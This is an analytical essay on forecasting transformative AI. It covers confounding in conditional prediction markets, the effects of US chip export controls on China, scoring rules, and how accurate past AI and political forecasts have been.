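A conditional prediction market lets people bet on what will happen if another event occurs, and refunds them if it doesn't. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger dynomight imagines a market on whether carbon emissions will rise if a treaty against them becomes law. Suppose the prices imply that a rise is more likely with the treaty than without it. The treaty might cause the rise, or rising emissions might frighten voters into demanding a treaty that has no effect.

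In 2022, a play-money market gave an 18% chance of a nuclear weapon being launched in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Its prices implied a 5.4% chance if NATO didn't. Part of that difference could arise because leaders willing to declare a no-fly zone might also take other risks, such as sending in tanks.

The same problem arises with AI and a war over Taiwan. In the invented example below, relations between the United States and China over the next twenty years are equally likely to be calm or tense. Tension makes war more likely. It also slows AI progress even if no war breaks out, because the two countries trade less and impose more restrictions.

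| | Calm relations | Tense relations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a war over Taiwan | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of transformative AI by 2046 without a war | 70% | 55% |
| Chance of transformative AI by 2046 with a war | 65% | 50% |

War lowers the chance of transformative AI by five percentage points in either case. But five out of six of the worlds with a war have tense relations, compared with about 36% of the worlds without one. The conditional forecasts are therefore

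with a war: 5/6 × 50% + 1/6 × 65% ≈ 53%

without a war: 0.36 × 55% + 0.64 × 70% ≈ 65%

The gap is 12 points, more than twice the effect of the war itself. Subtracting 12 points for the war and then more for trade restrictions would count the restrictions twice.

Asking when AGI will arrive if a war starts first can also make war appear to delay AGI when it has no effect. Suppose AGI has a 4.5% chance of arriving each year and war has a 3% chance of starting, and neither affects the other. AGI arrives after about 13 years on average in the worlds where it comes first, and about 22 years later than that in the worlds where war comes first. The gap arises because war is more likely to come first in worlds where AGI is slow to arrive.

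The conditional forecasts could even make a ban on training appear to speed up AGI, because governments are most likely to ban training when AI is advancing quickly. A market might therefore show AGI as more likely with a ban than without one, even if every trader thinks a ban would delay it. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which a society that relies on such markets makes the wrong decision for this kind of reason.

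The most reliable solution is to choose at random whether the event happens, as in a medical trial. Dynomight suggests doing this for a small share of decisions and refunding all bets on the rest. That could work for research grants but not for wars.

Setting an early date for the war can also help. If traders forecast AGI by 2046 on the condition that war starts in 2027, AGI in the 2030s cannot have influenced whether the war happened. Common causes such as tense relations could still affect both. Traders could forecast AGI separately for each combination of war and tension, as in the table, but only if they can define "tense" in a way that captures what matters. They should hold constant only what comes before the war, because a chip shortage that the war produces is part of its effect.

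### Conditional trees

A conditional tree shows which events would change a forecast and by how much. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, uses an infectious disease as an example. Learning that someone was vaccinated halves the estimated chance of infection, and then learning that they were exposed multiplies it by 3.5.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of the risk. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's "value of information", which is high if an event is reasonably likely and would change the forecast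 a lot.

For events by 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites. The sample was small, and the forecasters spent a minute or less on some answers. The study was about extinction, so its rankings don't show which events matter most for the date of transformative AI.

The method helps to find events worth watching, but the links in a tree don't have to be causal, and the interviewers didn't ask whether they were, according to a footnote. This matters especially for political events. A popular question about restrictions on compute scored only 0.13% of the highest possible value, compared with 6.34% for the best new question. The reason can't be determined from the score. The forecasters may have thought restrictions unlikely or ineffective, or two effects could have cancelled out, because restrictions could be a sign that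 AI has become dangerous while also making it safer.

A tree about Taiwan should therefore include US–China relations as a separate event before the war. The forecaster can then compare worlds with and without the war in which earlier relations were equally tense. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) turns four of the study's indicators into pairs of questions about the chance of extinction with and without each event. Similar pairs for AGI and war would be useful, provided nobody treats the difference between the answers as the effect of the war.

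### American chip export controls since 2022

American restrictions on selling AI chips to China are the best real case for studying these problems. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and on guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the part of the Commerce Department that issues the rules. It also uses two law firms' summaries, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) for the newest rule and Baker McKenzie's for the January 2026 change.

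| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China | Tighter |
| October–November 2023 | Controls widened, and extended to Chinese companies' operations abroad | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets out a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules | Tighter |
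| May 2025 | The government announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | The government lifts the H20 restriction | Looser |
| January 2026 | Officials consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Tighter |

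The policy changed direction several times, so there is no single "before" and "after" to compare. Some decisions also had little time to take effect. After the United States lifted its restriction on the H20, China restricted imports of the chip, so Nvidia's sales there don't show what American policy alone would have done.

The November rule shows that a political decision can have many causes. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Congress was considering tougher laws. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to protect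 relations with China.

If a scandal and a trade truce determined when the rule came into force, its timing had less to do with how fast AI was improving. Comparing the months before and after would then be a less misleading way to measure the rule's effect than it would be for a rule that responded to a powerful new model. But the effect may go beyond the rule's text, since Nvidia's halt on server shipments to South-east Asia went further than the licence requirement. The Straits Times notes that it was unclear whether the halt would be temporary.

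### What the controls did to China's compute

China has a small share of the world's AI compute, although estimates vary with what they count. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had fallen over time. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute, including chips its companies rent through the cloud.

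These figures are consistent with each other. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world total. Adding that to the 5% gives about 8%, and rented chips could account for most of the remaining gap to 10%.

How much of the shortage comes from the controls is harder to say, for four reasons:

- **Stockpiles.** Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's A100 for about two years before October 2022, and they bought H20s worth almost $18 billion before the restriction of April 2025. A rule can seem ineffective until such stocks are no longer enough.
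- **Smuggling.** Epoch AI's range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. Counting only legal sales therefore exaggerates the effect of the controls.
- **Domestic chips.** Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chipmakers are gaining market share as Beijing pushes data centres to buy from them. Some of that would have happened without American controls.
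- **Algorithmic efficiency.** Better algorithms may partly make up for a shortage of compute.

Smuggling differs from the others because it is largely a response to the controls. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of compute smuggled each year roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because the H20 restriction made smuggling more profitable. A forecaster should leave smuggling in the comparison to estimate what the actual rules did, and take it out to estimate what perfectly enforced rules would do. Domestic chips and better algorithms are also partly responses to the controls, so neither including nor excluding them is completely right.

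The evidence is still fairly strong that the controls reduced China's compute. Chinese companies paid extra for smuggled chips, which they probably wouldn't have done if they could buy enough legally. They also couldn't easily switch to Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations gives a similar figure of 4%, even with very generous assumptions about Huawei's production.

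### What the controls did to Chinese models

The effect on the quality of Chinese AI is much less clear. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025, the best Chinese models were four to fourteen months behind the best American ones, with an average of seven. For early 2026, it put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind the best closed ones. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so China's lag has probably not grown.

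People who think the controls are working point out that every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. On this view, Chinese developers have the talent to catch up but not the chips, and the lag would be shorter without the controls. The chip gap may also keep growing. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if China can't get foreign memory chips.

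Others see the small lag as a sign that the controls have failed. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a performance gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models (reported in Caixin Global, 2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, ranked third on an independent index. On this view, the controls have mainly encouraged smuggling and given Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips and more efficient methods.

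The lag between Chinese and American models is probably a poor measure of what the controls did. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, equal to a little over two years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. Chinese models are only months behind, so something other than compute must be making up the difference. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model from August 2025, scored about the same as the American model Grok 3 on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, with about a hundredth of the estimated training compute. Chinese developers can also learn from American models that are already public.

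Companies that face no such controls can also lag. Mistral, a French developer, released Medium 3 in May 2025, and it scored below DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, two Chinese models that had come out earlier. Mistral has its own disadvantages, but the comparison shows that being behind the United States is not in itself evidence that controls work.

The lag in months also depends on how fast the best models are improving. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A Chinese model 8 points behind would lag by 16 months at the slower rate and 7 months at the faster one. A technical change in America could halve the lag even if the gap in points stayed the same.

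So the controls probably lengthened the lag, but nobody has shown by how much. They probably have little effect on when transformative AI first arrives anywhere. Suppose that without controls China had twice as much compute, and that all the extra chips came out of the American supply. American developers would then have about 14% less compute, a loss equal to roughly two months of growth. The controls matter more for which country develops it first, and for how long an American pause could last before China caught up.

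### Dividing a revision between two causes

A forecaster can't always find out why AI progress changed, but she can record why her own forecast changed. Suppose she lowers her estimate of transformative AI within twenty years from 40% to 34% after a new chip ban and a disappointing benchmark result. The ban alone would have lowered it to 37%, and the benchmark result alone to 36%.

Separately, the two effects are 3 and 4 points, but together they lowered the forecast by only 6. The overlap makes sense because the ban may partly explain the disappointing result. If developers were already short of chips, a low score is weaker evidence that their methods have stopped improving.

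How much each piece of news seems to matter therefore depends on which one she considers first. To avoid this, she can average over both orders:

| Order | Points due to the ban | Points due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Ban first | 40 − 37 = 3 | 37 − 34 = 3 |
| Benchmark first | 36 − 34 = 2 | 40 − 36 = 4 |
| Average | **2.5** | **3.5** |

The averages add up to the full 6 points. Economists call this division the Shapley value, and it works for any number of causes. But three causes already have six possible orders and require eight forecasts, including one that uses none of the news and one that uses all of it.

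The calculation divides up the forecaster's revision, not the events themselves. If she later learns that the ban caused all of the disappointing result, the 3.5 points no longer count as evidence of a technical slowdown. She should also reconsider the 34%, because the ban alone would have justified a fall only to 37%.

### Practical checks

Some indicators respond quickly to policy and others hardly at all, so a forecaster should watch both kinds. The table shows what she would expect in the first year or so.

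| Indicator | After a political shock | After a technical slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold and installed | Growth falls quickly | Growth continues until investors lose confidence |
| Performance at a fixed amount of training compute | Keeps improving at first | Improves more slowly |
| Developers in countries the policy doesn't cover | Little change | Slow down too |

A political shock becomes harder to tell from a change in the technical trend over time, because a lasting chip shortage eventually slows algorithmic progress too. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment as the most robust signals of AI progress, but policy affects both directly. A forecaster who relies mainly on them should be especially careful not to mistake a new export rule for a technical limit.

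Each time she revises the forecast, she should also write down why, and what the forecast would have been after each piece of news alone. If the government later withdraws the ban in the example, she can start by adding back about 2.5 points and then check whether the benchmark result still looks as weak.

Organisers should ask for forecasts with and without a political event, and state what stays the same in both. For example, a question might ask for the chance of transformative AI by 2046 if the United States bans all exports of AI chips in March 2027 because of a trade dispute unrelated to AI. A second version would assume the same dispute but no ban. Forecasters then have no reason to treat the ban as a sign of rapid AI progress or worse relations with China. The difference between their two answers is therefore much closer to the effect they expect the ban to have.

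## Checking the forecasts against what happened

Nobody can score a forecast of transformative AI by 2046 until the AI arrives or 2046 ends. Until then, readers can check how the same forecasters did on questions with earlier deadlines. This helps only if forecasters who are right about next year's AI test scores also tend to be right about more distant events.

Older long-range forecasts are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was close, at about 6.1 billion, but the forecast had no probability or margin of error, so nobody can tell whether the forecasters were too confident. Many old forecasts are too vague to check.

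### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score:

(*f* − *x*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 90% chance to an event scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

A forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes that an event has a 56% chance and reports *f*, her expected score is 0.56(1 − *f*)² + 0.44*f*², which is lowest when *f* is 0.56.

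The Brier score hardly separates very low forecasts from each other. If transformative AGI arrives by 2043, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% forecast will score 0.99 and a 10% forecast will score 0.81. The logarithmic score, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would be 5.5 for the first and 2.3 for the second. The logarithmic score is therefore better for identifying who dismissed a disaster too easily.

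A single event is weak evidence of who forecasts well. Suppose one person gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2046 and another gives it 30%. If it arrives, the odds that the first person had the better estimate only double. If they gave these same probabilities for each of ten unrelated events and six happened, the odds would rise almost sevenfold. But questions about AI are rarely unrelated, because the same burst of progress can settle several at once.

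### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous eighteen months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
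|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
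| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like those with a Millennium Prize | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd had given only a 7% chance to such a solution by December 2027, which scores 0.86. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

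The choice of questions limits what the review can show. Most of the questions measure test results or revenue, and all of them depend on the same rapid progress, so six misses are much weaker evidence than six unrelated misses would be. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss after he knew the results. Company leaders mostly made loose public statements, which cannot be given a Brier score. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economy-wide output or employment by now.

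Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with scores at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The larger errors again underestimated progress.

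Todd traces his errors to two causes. He had expected progress to slow partway back to its pre-2024 pace, and it didn't. He had also overlooked that raising a test score from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as raising it from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes in late 2025. If other forecasters have made the same corrections, readers who adjust today's forecasts for the errors of 2025 will overcorrect.

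### Resolved questions from the 2022 tournament

The 2022 persuasion tournament is a fairer test, because its organisers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Four of the 38 concern AI, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

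| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

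Forecasters in the same tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about their own fields.

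Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. This is some evidence for the trend models over the next few years, though many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

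### Cotra's predictions for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she gave an easier task about an 80% chance and a harder one about 20%. She scored the predictions in August in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models.

| Area | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
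| Playing games | Done: beat a Pokémon game | Not done: match a top player of Slay the Spire 2 |
| Organising events | Unclear: a child's birthday party | Far from done: a wedding with 100 guests |
| Making videos | Close: a coherent four-minute film | Not done: a film of festival quality |
| Designing games | Probably done: a simple visual novel | Not done: a very good text game |
| Mathematics | Done: the hardest Olympiad problem of 2026 | Arguably done: a paper fit for a top journal |

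If Cotra's probabilities were right, about five of the ten predictions should come true by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). At a steady pace, about three would have come true by mid-August, and roughly four had. This fits her conclusion that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but a difference of one is weak evidence.

The errors also varied by area. AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics but roughly on schedule in organising events, which requires reliability and judgement over weeks of dealing with other people. Much ordinary work is more like organising events than solving Olympiad problems.

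### Forecasts of borders and nuclear weapons

The best evidence on long-range political forecasts comes from questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997. Once 25 years had passed, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also estimated the chance of 40 border changes and secessions.

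| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

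Errors grew in every row as people forecast further ahead, but people could still beat a simple rule when forecasting 25 years out. On average, nuclear specialists gave a 72% chance to countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and a 9% chance to those that didn't. Specialists on borders did no better than anyone else.

Another measure is how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happens than to one that doesn't. Guessing would do this half the time. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), by Tetlock and colleagues, reports that nuclear specialists did so 98% of the time over five years and 97% over 25. On borders, the figure fell from 86% over five years to 75% over 25.

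These results are encouraging for twenty-year forecasts of politics, but the samples were small, and Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance. Many of the questions were also easy, such as whether Sweden would build a nuclear weapon, which few people expected.

The study also shows how one event could have changed the ranking. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while other forecasters gave 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others. The border questions included China and Taiwan, and people who expected no change there have been right so far, but they would probably have been right even if the risk of war had been substantial.

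### Whether skill in one field carries over

In Tetlock's study, knowledge helped people forecast the development of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders. Tetlock and colleagues agree with the political scientist Daniel Treisman that expertise helps most when events follow patterns that specialists can learn but outsiders miss. Building a bomb requires a known series of steps, whereas borders change for many local reasons. By this reasoning, AI specialists should have an advantage in forecasting compute or test scores, but no clear advantage in forecasting how a government will react to mass unemployment.

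Superforecasters, whose good records are mostly in politics, did worse than experts at forecasting AI in both the tournament and Todd's review. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* had warned in 2023 that there was little evidence their skill extended to technical subjects or distant dates. Their results on AI don't imply that they are worse at forecasting political or military events, such as a blockade.

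Accuracy on short-run questions may not even show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between people's short-run accuracy and their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. The same problem affects AI forecasters. Alexander says researchers still need to learn how much of these systems' success on ordinary questions carries over to less familiar ones.

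### Always twenty years away

An older reason to distrust twenty-year forecasts of AI is that forecasters have long favored that range. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since the 1950s and found that the most common prediction was 15 to 25 years ahead. They found no support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

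They also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noted that their public data had no column identifying experts. They had apparently used a column for whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so some people, such as Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title.

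The main pattern still holds after the correction, but it is weaker. Armstrong sorted the predictions again and found that 36% fell between 10 and 25 years ahead. The share was 54% for people working on AGI and 27% for other AI researchers.

The sample was also skewed. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion guide, points out that people who publish predictions about AI have usually already decided that it is important. It also quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that twenty years is "the sweet spot" for people who predict radical change.

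Successive forecasts can keep putting AI twenty years away without being mistaken, because a constant yearly chance of arrival produces the same pattern. If forecasters in 1950, 1970 and 1990 had each correctly given AI a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance that it had not arrived by 2010.

Forecast dates have also stopped moving later. Surveys from the late 2010s put the median date for human-level AI around 2060, more than forty years ahead, and the 2023 survey put it at 2047. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the medians from LEAP's experts and superforecasters are now 24 and 21 years ahead, back in the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be popular. Their finding is therefore a reason to ask how a forecaster arrived at twenty years, but it shouldn't lower an estimate based on explicit evidence.

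### How far to move towards the faster forecasters

On the tournament's four AI questions, experts gave the actual outcomes about 2.8 times the probability that superforecasters did, on a geometric average. If the four results reflect a single surprise, a reader who had trusted both groups equally should now give the experts a weight of roughly 74%. If the results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65 and the weight roughly 98%. The 74% figure is closer to the truth because the same improvements in language models led to all four results.

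In 2022, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050, and the five AI experts who answered gave 46%. The combined forecast is 33% with equal weights and 39% with a weight of 74% on the experts.

This correction is of little use for current forecasts, because LEAP's superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than its experts do. It is more useful to ask whether both groups still underestimate the pace of progress. If progress over the next twenty years is 30% to 50% faster than LEAP's experts expect, as it was for Cotra's milestones, those years would bring as much progress as the experts expect in 26 to 30 years. Because the experts give only an 80% chance to AGI before 2100, their overall chance is about 33% by the end of 2046, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures gives 43% after 26 years and 48% after 30, so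 the forecast for the end of 2046 would rise from 33% to between 43% and 48%.

That is probably too large a correction. Cotra doesn't think she should mechanically raise her own forecasts of more extreme milestones, such as the point when a leading company would rather lose its technical staff than its AI agents. One reason is that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. LEAP's panellists had also already seen some of their earlier forecasts fail when they gave these dates. **Raising the experts' spring forecast by five to ten percentage points seems reasonable.**

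Forecasts that changed in response to METR's November report need a smaller correction or none, because they already include much of this evidence.

### Economic transformation and war

Accurate forecasts of test scores are much weaker evidence of when AI will transform the economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish what AI can do from how widely people use it and how much it changes society. They also note that too few forecasts in the field have resolved to check anyone's calibration. Over the past two years, AI went from failing most FrontierMath problems to solving almost all of them, without a large effect on output or employment. People who expect those effects soon and people who expect them to take thirty years could both have predicted the scores correctly.

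Suppose recent progress proved that researchers will find the algorithms and that AI will learn new skills faster than people do, which are two of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps. Raising both to 100% would increase their estimate only from 0.4% to 1.7%, because the other eight depend on costs, robots, chip production and politics. Readers may find the estimates for those eight much too low, but AI's results in mathematics can't show whether they are.

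Forecasts of war are even harder to check. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a war over Taiwan at 1% a year and another puts it at 3%. Five years of peace would favour the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1. Favouring it by 3 to 1 would take about 54 years of peace, which is too long to help anyone decide how much the risk of war should lower a forecast for 2046.

Organisers can learn more by asking the same people about smaller, more frequent events, such as new export restrictions, military exercises around Taiwan and changes in chip shipments. A few dozen such questions a year would show whether a forecaster follows the politics well, but not whether her probability for a war is right, because small incidents and wars can have different causes.
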